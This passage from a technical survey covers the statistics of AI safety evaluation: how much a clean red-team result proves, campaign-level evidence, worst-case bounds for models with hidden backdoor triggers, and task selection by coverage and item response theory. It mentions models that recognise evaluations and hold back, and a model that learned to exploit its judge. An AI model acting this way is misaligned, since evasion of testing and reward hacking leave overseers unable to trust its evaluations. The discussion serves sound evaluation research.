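Huang also tried running the cheapest τ-bench tasks first. The cheapest quarter accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but the sample never represented the customer-service domains properly. When the evaluator had to decide anyway, it missed four of the five real leads of more than 5 points.

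These percentages describe finished leaderboards, and the τ-bench result comes from only four agents, so they are a poor guide to what share of a new pool an evaluator should run. They do show that a rule such as "run a quarter of the tasks" can be more than enough for one benchmark and nearly useless for another.

### What a clean result shows

Sometimes the model never shows the dangerous behaviour in the sample. If each of $n$ independent trials has probability $p$ of showing it, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance below 5% for a rate of 1%, the evaluator needs

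$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 trials. For a rate of 0.1% it takes 2,995.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. After $n$ clean trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. With 520 trials, the bound is 0.57%.

The trials have to be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Running one task 299 times without a success gives strong evidence about that task and very little about the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example where it matters whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can estimate how many prompts fail at least once in five attempts,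 but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the model is either unsafe, with rate $p_u$, or acceptable, with a lower rate $p_s = r p_u$. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

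Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged.

If the evaluator wants a clean result to shrink the odds to at most a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, then $\Lambda_0$ must be at most $\tau$. Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\!\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

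Kaur's main example uses AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, and sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate. The table also shows what would happen to an evaluator who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe.

| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief after 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% | 458 |
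| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |

Passing all 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model lacks the more common behaviour, but very weak evidence that it lacks the rarer one, because even the unsafe model would pass them all 59% of the time.

A single failure in the 520 prompts has likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

At the 0.1% rate this is 1.54, so one failure shifts belief more than a clean result does. At the 1% rate, Kaur finds that a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence, on a logarithmic scale. That difference is less striking because one failure also favours the acceptable model at this rate, since the unsafe model would have produced about five.

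How small $\tau$ should be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator begins with even odds, Kaur's rule requires $\tau = 0.01$. That takes 915 clean trials at an unsafe rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Solving for the rate instead shows what a budget can achieve. If the evaluator can afford at most $N_{\max}$ trials, a clean result can reach the standard $\tau$ only when the unsafe rate is above

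$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

If the acceptable rate of a dangerous behaviour is half the unsafe rate, 100,000 trials that show no such behaviour can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only when the unsafe rate is above about 0.0014%. Tests of agents allow far fewer trials. At \$397 per run, \$100,000 buys about 250 runs, which raises the threshold to about 0.55%. For unsafe rates below that, a better way of eliciting the behaviour or a method for extrapolating beyond the sample may be more useful than more funding for the same kind of test.

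The limit depends on what counts as acceptable. If an acceptable model never shows the behaviour, $r$ is zero and the required samples are about half as large. The limit also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. Including partial help raises the rates and can make a clean result informative again.

### Why attack success is not enough

A skilled attacker may draw out dangerous behaviour far more often than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur's formula covers this if $q_1$ is the probability that one attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ unsuccessful campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

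$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds by the same amount if the unsafe rate were 0.1%.

Suppose instead that the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the judge counts harmless answers as dangerous. Five failed campaigns would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6. If both figures were 90%, failed campaigns would not change the odds. The campaign's success rate against unsafe models is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone does not determine how much a failed campaign should lower the odds.

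These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate $q_1$, the evaluator can run the attack on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds against them. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and holds back, the success rate on the reference model will overstate how well the procedure works. Estimating $q_0$ is harder still, because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

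If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the previous reply, those prompts make up one campaign. Counting them as 100 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Failures that finite testing can miss

So far the tests have resembled the use that the evaluator cares about. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a case where they don't. The model misbehaves only on inputs with a hidden trigger and otherwise behaves exactly like a safe model. Inputs with the trigger make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution and a larger share $\delta$ of real use. The evaluator sees only outputs and has no data from real use.

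With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, $n$ random tests contain no trigger. The evaluator then has no way to tell the two models apart, although their risks in real use differ by at least $\delta L$, where $L$ is the extra harm on a triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any estimate must be wrong by at least half that gap for one of the two. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the models the expected error is no less than

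$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If triggers appear in 0.1% of tests and 10% of real use, and $L$ is 1, the bound after 100 tests is 2.3 percentage points. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 tests to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one trigger.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results does not remove the problem, but the proven bound is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-n\varepsilon).$$

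With the same numbers, it guarantees an error of only about 0.02 points. The construction behind this result scatters the trigger at random over all inputs, so on average the trigger is as rare in real use as in testing. To make the trigger common in real use but practically impossible for an adaptive evaluator to find, Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption and a secret key that lets someone write triggering inputs.

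These are all worst-case results about models built to be hard to test. Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Testing on real traffic would also weaken the passive bound, because it brings $\varepsilon$ closer to $\delta$.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a limit that needs no difference between testing and use. Their evaluator knows the full list of tasks, which are all the strings of $b$ bits, and may choose tests adaptively. The goal is to count the tasks on which the model fails, to within $M$. They show that $T$ tests cannot do this reliably for every model in a broad class if

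$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{b-2}.$$

The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive tasks at a random position. Under the condition above, the tests miss the block at least three quarters of the time, and the two models then give identical answers on every test. Any estimate of the number of failures is then the same for both models, so it is off by more than $M$ for at least one of them. With 30-bit tasks, there are about a billion possible tasks, and even a million tests could not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with 201 failures.

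The result assumes that the model could be any function that a small electronic circuit can compute. Such a circuit can easily check whether a task lies in a particular block, so even a simple model can have the hidden failures. Estimating an average requires no assumptions about the model's structure. An evaluator who samples tasks at random can estimate the second model's average failure rate, which is about 0.00002%, to within a few percentage points.

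Stronger assumptions can also make exact certification easy. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in chosen positions is odd or even. A wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests miss the error only about one time in a thousand. An evaluator who generalizes from a few successful tests to every task has to argue that the model's failures are similarly spread out.

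## Selecting tasks that cover the pool

Random sampling makes no use of what the evaluator knows about the tasks before running them. If a pool has 40 versions of one problem and a single version of another, a random sample of ten will contain at least nine near-copies of the first and will probably miss the second. Coverage-based selection uses a measure of similarity between tasks to avoid selecting near-copies. It needs no results from the model under test, and in some forms no results from any model.

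### A score for coverage

The evaluator first needs a number $w_{ij}$ for how similar task $i$ is to task $j$, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The evaluator can compute it from the text of the tasks. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The evaluator can also use the results of earlier models, treating two tasks as similar if the same models succeed on both.

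A *coverage objective* scores a set of tasks by how well it represents the whole pool. One such score is *facility location*, named after the problem of placing a few facilities so that every customer has one nearby. For a selected set $A$ it is

$$F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}.$$

Each task in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest selected task, and a selected task contributes 1 for itself.

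Suppose a pool has six tasks. Tasks a, b and c have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, d and e have a similarity of 0.6, and the similarity between these two groups is 0.1. Task f resembles none of the others. The *greedy algorithm* starts with an empty set and keeps adding the task that raises the score most. The table shows how much each task would add to the score.

| Task | As the first pick | After a | After a and d |
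|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.0 | selected | selected |
| b or c | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| d | 1.9 | 1.4 | selected |
| e | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| f | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first pick is task a, which adds 1 for itself, 0.9 each for b and c, and 0.1 each for d and e. Tasks b and c would add just as much, so alphabetical order breaks the tie. The second pick is d, which raises its own contribution from 0.1 to 1 and e's from 0.1 to 0.6. The third is f.

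With a budget of two tasks, the evaluator runs a and d but not f. No other pair has a higher coverage score, but f may be the dangerous task. In a larger pool, the algorithm would pick f even later, because f can never add more than 1 to the score, whereas the first pick from a group of 50 near-copies adds almost 50.

The numbers in each row of the table never rise from left to right. This property is *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. A score $F$ is submodular if, whenever $A$ is a subset of $B$ and $v$ is a task outside $B$,

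$$F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{v\}) - F(B).$$

Facility location has this property because each task's best similarity to the selected set can only go up as the set grows, which leaves less for the next pick to improve.

### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

There are more than $10^{81}$ ways to choose 50 tasks from the 869 in ExploitGym, too many to check. In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if the score is submodular, is zero for the empty set and never falls when a task is added, the greedy shortcut reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size.

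The proof is short. Let $\text{OPT}$ be the best score for $k$ tasks and $F_t$ the greedy score after $t$ picks. Adding all $k$ tasks of the best set would raise the score by at least $\text{OPT} - F_t$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those tasks would by itself add $1/k$ of that amount, and the greedy pick adds at least as much. Each pick therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, so that

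$$\text{OPT} - F_k \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^k \text{OPT} \;\le\; \frac{\text{OPT}}{e}.$$

When tasks have different prices, repeatedly picking the task with the largest gain per dollar that still fits the budget can produce a score far below the best affordable one. Suppose the budget is \$100, one task adds 1 for \$1, and another adds 50 for \$100. The algorithm buys the first and can then no longer afford the second. It can avoid this by comparing its final set with the best single affordable task and keeping whichever scores higher. Krause and Guestrin showed in 2005 that this reaches at least half of $1-1/e$, or about 32%, of the best affordable score.

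Both guarantees apply to the coverage score, which is computed from the similarities the evaluator supplied. They don't limit the error in the estimated success rate. If the similarities are wrong, the selected tasks may have a good coverage score without representing the pool well.

Greedy selection can also get closer to the optimum than its guarantees require. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found that on four tables of benchmark results, greedily chosen sets of three benchmarks averaged at least 98.8% of the best possible facility-location score. In practice, the method is limited by how well this coverage score tracks prediction accuracy. In Smola's random sets of five benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 on the most complete table but 0.31 on one with many gaps.

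### Coverage against information

Most of Smola's study compares objectives to find which predicts best. It uses eleven tables of public results, each with a row per model and a column per benchmark. The largest has 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few of them should reveal a lot about the rest.

The procedure sets aside a tenth of the models and estimates the correlations between benchmarks from the others. A selection method then picks a few benchmarks, and a linear regression uses the held-out models' scores on those few to predict their remaining scores. $R^2$ measures the share of the variance in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the other models' average. Smola repeated this on 50 splits of the models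 and compared the selection methods on each one.

Two of the methods were coverage objectives. *Facility location* scores each benchmark by its highest correlation with any one selected benchmark, while *explained variance* scores it by how well all the selected benchmarks together predict it. Two others came from sensor placement theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the selected scores are as a group, so it favours benchmarks that are hard to predict from the others in the set. *Mutual information* measures how much the selected scores reduce uncertainty about the unselected ones. The table shows $R^2$ on four of the eleven tables when five benchmarks are selected.

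| Data | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Tests of text-embedding models, 263 models | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards, 118 models | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, 83 models | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

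Smola made 32 comparisons across all eleven tables, using sets of three, five and ten benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 of them, mutual information in 15 and random selection in 16, and never significantly worse than any of the three. Explained variance beat facility location in six comparisons, by at most 0.005. Smola recommends facility location because these two methods perform almost equally and only facility location has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the data.

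The information objectives do worse because they favour the wrong benchmarks. Smola illustrates this with an invented suite of three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. The coverage objectives pick a chemistry test, which stands in for the other two, and then the average, which stands in for the two tests it combines. Entropy also starts with a chemistry test but then picks the outlier. Mutual information starts with the average, because the other tests predict it so well, and then picks two of the chemistry tests.

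The same thing happens with real data. On the pooled leaderboards, selecting by mutual information usually picked the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, first. The estimated correlations implied that the other benchmarks jointly explained 95% of its variance, but it predicted them with an $R^2$ of only 0.17 when used alone, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy questions. Noise in the correlations can't fully explain this, because the information objectives also trail on MMLU, where no scores are missing.

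The first version of the study, from May 2026, recommended mutual information, but Smola has withdrawn that advice. Mutual information had seemed to beat entropy for small sets, but all benchmarks tie exactly at entropy's first step, and rounding errors had determined which one was selected.

All of this assumes that the goal is to predict the scores left out. If the similarities in the six-task example were correlations, maximizing entropy would select a and then f, because a's score does not help predict f's. This is a weakness when estimating the average. An evaluator worried about a single unusual task might prefer this selection, although unusual tasks are often harmless.

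Careful selection helps most when the budget is tiny. On the embedding tests, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 with one benchmark, but with five the lead was only 0.023 and no longer significant. Careful selection also needs enough earlier results. On BenchPress, too few models had scores on the same benchmarks, and no method was significantly better than random. The estimated correlations did not reveal this problem. They implied an $R^2$ of 0.756 for the explained-variance selection, but its actual $R^2$ was −0.085.

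### Newer models and real prices

An evaluator chooses tasks using old models and then tests a new one. Smola imitated this by splitting some of the tables by date. On the HELM Lite leaderboard, Smola used 30 early models to choose five benchmarks for 61 later ones. Facility location reached 0.718, compared with 0.509 for mutual information and 0.382 for random selection. On the second Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 0.736, 0.706 and 0.655, in the same order. Some of this accuracy comes from tracking a general shift between old and new models, and the HELM Lite figure for facility location drops to 0.371 when measured against the new models' own average.

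Results were unstable on benchmark data from the research group Epoch AI, where new models scored far above old ones. With a July 2024 cutoff, the facility location method reached 0.882 and the explained variance method reached 0.286, but with a January 2026 cutoff they reached 0.441 and 0.719. For the January 2025 cutoff, no method did better than guessing the new models' own average. This data set is probably the closest in the study to the situation of a dangerous-capability evaluator, who tests a frontier model because it may be much better than its predecessors.

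The selected tasks also cover only the types of capability that the evaluator considered when choosing them. When Smola hid one type of embedding test during selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that type no better than random ones did. A set of tasks chosen to cover hacking and biology therefore can't be expected to predict much about a model's ability to do autonomous research.

Accounting for how much of the budget each task uses matters most when the budget is small. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With a budget of 1% of all questions, facility location reached 0.836 when it took subject size into account and 0.373 when it ignored size, because it then used the budget on large subjects. Random selection reached 0.707. Choosing the smallest subjects first also worked well and slightly beat size-aware facility location at three of seven budgets. On the embedding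 tests, accounting for budget use made no significant difference.

The prices have to reflect what each task actually costs to run, which the number of test items doesn't reliably indicate. On HELM Lite, that number had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the number of tokens processed. With agents, failed runs tend to cost the most, so dividing each task's gain by its price biases the sample towards tasks that earlier models could solve. A regression can correct for some of this bias, but a plain average of the results can't.

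### From benchmarks to single tasks

Smola selects whole benchmarks, so applying the findings to single tasks or prompts is an inference. Correlations between single runs of individual tasks are much noisier than those between benchmark scores, because each run gives only a success or failure, while a benchmark score averages over many questions. A pool of dangerous tasks may also have results from only a few earlier models.

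Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. They applied facility location to individual prompts, using a pool of 61,498 from 35 benchmarks that covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. They computed similarities from the text of each prompt together with its answer, tests or other grading information where available. They compared 18 models' scores on the selected prompts with their scores on the full pool. The table gives the average relative error, first within each of the five capability areas and then for the overall score, where errors in different areas can cancel.

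| Selection | By area, 80 prompts | Overall, 80 prompts | By area, 200 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Random | 21.3% | 8.4% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Farthest from those already selected | 29.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.2% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 67.8% |

Facility location cut the error by roughly a third compared with random selection, a worthwhile gain for only some extra computing. The last two rows show how selecting prompts for other goals affects the estimated average. Always adding the prompt farthest from the current selection would find task f on the second pick, but with 80 prompts it gave worse estimates than random selection. Choosing the hardest prompts was far worse, for the same reason that the 100 most dangerous tasks in the invented pool overstated its average.

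These were general capability tests, and the method did use some model results. Almost any two prompts have some similarity, so the first few picks appear to cover nearly everything and later picks appear to add little. Yao and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest similarities for each prompt, using results from 12 models at a time to decide how many to keep. They also set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which spreads the selection across benchmarks. Facility location still beat random selection without that rule.

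Similarities based on the 18 models' results worked less well than those based on text. When Yao and colleagues estimated them from different groups of 12 models, the rank correlation between the estimates was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark. *Learning More from Less* (2026) similarly reports that many different questions become indistinguishable when there are only a few earlier models. There is still some dispute about whether chosen subsets beat random ones at all, though *BayesAME* (2026) finds a clear advantage when the evaluator has continuous scores and a varied set of earlier models.

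### Similar wording, different behaviour

Text similarity is only useful if models behave similarly on similar texts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes models that accept a harmless request in one phrasing and refuse a close paraphrase. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the accuracy of two small models fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on reworded science questions. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, so the share of questions whose outcome changed was larger than the fall in accuracy.

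Other tests found that rewording had little effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, compared 50 cases with reworded versions. In one of its tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts about which of two problems to deal with first, and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models.

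These findings are compatible because the second pair reports changes in averages. If rewording turns five successes into failures and five failures into successes, the average stays the same, even though ten tasks have different results from their paraphrases. Text similarity may therefore be good enough for estimating an average rate but unreliable for deciding whether a particular task is safe to skip.

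Hacking tasks with nearly identical text can differ greatly in practice. Test cases for the two browser versions that Astra broke 12 hours apart might differ by only one line about the browsers' protections. An evaluator who knows the subject can build such details into the similarity measure, for instance by setting a low similarity between tasks with different protections.

### Varied wording, same strategy

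The opposite mistake is to take varied wording for varied content. It is common in automated red-teaming, where one AI model writes prompts to provoke failures in another and the developer wants those prompts to be diverse. The usual measure is Self-BLEU, which compares the words and short phrases that prompts share. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses it as the main measure, to match earlier work. A second measure uses embeddings. If $e_p$ is the vector for prompt $p$ and $\mathcal{N}_k(p)$ contains the $k$ prompts most similar to it, the diversity of $p$ is

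$$D(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}_k(p)} \cos(e_p, e_q).$$

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) checked these measures on sets of harmful prompts whose topics were known. Three sets covered many topics but used a single wording template, and their average embedding diversity was between 0.21 and 0.27. Three others used many templates but stayed on one topic. Two of these scored 0.49 and 0.50, about twice as high as the sets that covered many topics.

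Ding and colleagues propose taking the vectors from a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise categories of harm. One classifier ranked the sets correctly, scoring the many-topic sets 0.11 to 0.15 and the single-topic sets 0.03 to 0.05. With another, the two groups overlapped and a single-topic set scored highest. Using a safety classifier therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking, and an evaluator should check the measure on sets whose variety is known before relying on it.

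Covering different topics does not guarantee variety, because two prompts on different topics can rely on the same weakness in the model. A fix for one may then fix both. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that automated red-teaming systems kept reusing similar strategies, and that measures of text difference did not prevent this. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that prompts with diverse embeddings may not differ in attack style or risk category.

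The most careful test of this problem comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then compared their answers with measures based on word overlap and embeddings. Rewording alone could make these measures rate solutions with the same approach as less similar than solutions with different approaches. Existing measures could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse at telling two from three. An AI judge did better, agreeing with the human labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. But when Lee and colleagues trained a model to score well with such a judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of using a wider range of approaches.

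An alternative is to sort the failures into categories and measure how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026) does this separately for the consequence of a failure, the method and the place where the harmful instruction entered. If a share $s_c$ of the failures falls into category $c$ and there are $K$ categories, its two measures are the Gini–Simpson index and normalised entropy:

$$G = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{K} s_c^2, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} s_c \ln s_c .$$

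$G$ is the probability that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories. $H$ is 1 if the failures are spread evenly over all the categories and 0 if they are all in one.

$G$ and $H$ can disagree about which set of failures is more diverse, so *ASPIRE* reports both. Suppose there are ten categories and 100 failures. If 50 failures fall into each of two categories, $G$ is 0.50 and $H$ is 0.30. If 82 fall into one category and two into each of the other nine, $G$ is 0.32 and $H$ is 0.38. The first set is more diverse by $G$ but less diverse by $H$. Neither measure can reveal a kind of failure that the list of categories leaves out.

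### Drawing at random within clusters

Even with good similarities, greedy selection has a statistical defect. It picks the same tasks every time, so each task's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the procedure selects it, is either 1 or 0. Weighting the selected tasks can't correct for the ones that are never selected.

Suppose that the success rates in the six-task pool are as follows, and that running a task reveals its rate exactly.

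| Task | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The average is 35%. Task c reads almost like a and b, but the model is much better at it. With a budget of three, the greedy algorithm selects a, d and f. Since a stands for three tasks, d for two and f for one, the evaluator would naturally weight the results accordingly:

$$\frac{3(10\%) + 2(20\%) + 1(60\%)}{6} \approx 21.7\%.$$

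Repeating the whole procedure gives 21.7% again, so nothing in the results hints at the error, and c is never run.

The evaluator can fix this by using the similarities only to group tasks, then choosing at random within each group. The clusters {a, b, c}, {d, e} and {f} become *strata*, which are groups that each contribute a set number of randomly drawn tasks. Drawing one task from each gives a, b and c an inclusion probability of 1/3, d and e 1/2, and f 1. With the same weights of 3, 2 and 1, the estimate now averages 35%.

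However, a single estimate can be far too high or far too low, ranging here from 21.7% to 58.3% depending on which tasks are drawn. Larger samples narrow that range, but they would correct the greedy estimate only once they reached c.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the clusters are bad, as long as the evaluator fixes them in advance and draws tasks at random from each one. Clusters that group tasks with different success rates only make the estimate less precise. Simple random sampling is also unbiased, since every task has the same known probability of being chosen. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes that random sampling can perform competitively on large, redundant collections but tends to fall behind when the sample is a very small share of the whole. Stratifying by cluster ensures that every cluster appears in the sample.

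Task f is a cluster of one, so it enters every sample. If a pool has 200 unusual tasks like f and the budget covers only 50 tasks, the evaluator can put the unusual ones into a single stratum and draw some of them at random. This keeps the estimate of the average unbiased but leaves most of the unusual tasks untested.

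## Selecting tasks from the results of earlier models

Coverage-based selection can work from the text of the tasks alone. If earlier models have already attempted the pool, the evaluator can also use their results to find the tasks that strong models solve and weak ones don't. Running only those tasks reduces the number of runs needed to rank a new model against the old ones, but it is a much riskier way to find out whether the new model has crossed a danger threshold.

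### What a table of results shows

Suppose four earlier models have attempted a large pool of tasks. Over the whole pool, model A solved the fewest and model D the most. Here are their results on five of the tasks.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| 2 | failed | solved | solved | solved |
| 3 | failed | failed | solved | solved |
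| 4 | solved | failed | solved | failed |
| 5 | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Tasks 2 and 3 are useful for ranking because the stronger models solved them and the weaker ones failed. The results on task 4 don't follow the overall order, which could be due to luck, a faulty grading rule or a skill that the rest of the pool doesn't measure. Tasks 1 and 5 don't help with ranking because each had the same outcome for every model. A method that looks for differences between models will drop both, even though task 5 may be the attack that the evaluator is most worried about.

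### Difficulty, discrimination and information

*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, summarises the whole table in a few numbers. In its two-parameter form, each AI model has an ability $\theta$, and each task $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

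Difficulty and ability are measured on the same scale, and a language model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Discrimination is how steeply the probability of solving the task rises with ability around that point. Task 3 would get a high discrimination and task 4 a low one. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted this statistical model to the results of 102 language models and found that many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

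The *Fisher information* of a task measures how much one run of it narrows down the model's ability:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,p_j(\theta)\,\big(1-p_j(\theta)\big).$$

If a task has discrimination 2 and its difficulty matches the model's ability, the success probability is 50% and the information is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. If its difficulty is two units above the model's ability, the success probability is 1.8% and the information is $4 \times 0.018 \times 0.982 \approx 0.07$. A task two units too easy provides the same information as one two units too hard. About 14 runs of such mismatched tasks provide as much information as one run of the matched task.

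The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. This formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent once ability is fixed. Near-copies of a task violate that assumption, so they add less information than the formula implies.

### Adaptive testing

The evaluator doesn't know the new model's ability in advance, so *adaptive testing* estimates it during testing. Starting from a guess, the evaluator runs the task with the most information at the current estimate, updates the estimate from the result, and repeats until the budget runs out.

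Suppose there are five tasks with discrimination 2 and difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the evaluator starts with a bell-curve guess centred on 0. The evaluator runs the task at 0 first. If the model solves it, the estimate rises to about 0.5, and the next task is the one at 1. If the model solves that too, the estimate rises to about 1.1, and the next task is the one at 2. If the model fails the task at 1, the estimate drops to about 0.3, and the closest remaining task is the one at −1.

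To predict a score for the whole pool, the evaluator keeps the observed results for the tasks that ran and uses the final ability estimate to fill in $p_j(\theta)$ for the others. This step matters because the plain average of adaptively chosen tasks can be badly off. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, measured this on two agent benchmarks, with 107 agents on one and 65 on the other. When predicting each agent's score, they removed all agents built on the same model family from the earlier results. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

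| Tasks and estimate | SWE-bench Verified, 5 tasks | 20 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 17.5 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Adaptive, plain average | 15.1 | 7.2 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Random, item response model | 8.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Adaptive, item response model | 6.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

An error of 3.4 points is small for an estimate from only 20 tasks. Most of the improvement over the plain average of random tasks comes from the item response model, and adaptive selection adds a smaller gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive selection made the plain average of 20 tasks much less accurate.

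Johnson and Helm also had an AI model summarise the record of what each agent did during a run, and compared the summaries with those of earlier agents. With a single random task on SWE-bench Verified, this reduced the error from 12.7 points to 8.1. The method doesn't require grading the new agent's runs, which could help where expert graders are scarce. In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues train a policy to choose the tasks whose outcomes best predict the rest.

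### Savings on safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. One was the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Here "ability" means safety, so a model that answers the biology questions correctly gets a lower ability value.

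For each benchmark, they held out 10 models at random and fitted the item response model to the others, repeating this for 70 to 100 random splits. They then checked how well a small set of questions reproduced the held-out models' ranking on the full benchmark. They aimed for a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

Besides adaptive testing, they built fixed subsets that work for every model. Their best general method adds the question that most reduces the sum of the standard errors of the earlier models' ability estimates. The table shows how many questions adaptive testing needed to reach the target, and the correlation the other methods achieved using the same number of questions.

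| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Needed by adaptive testing | Fixed subset | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
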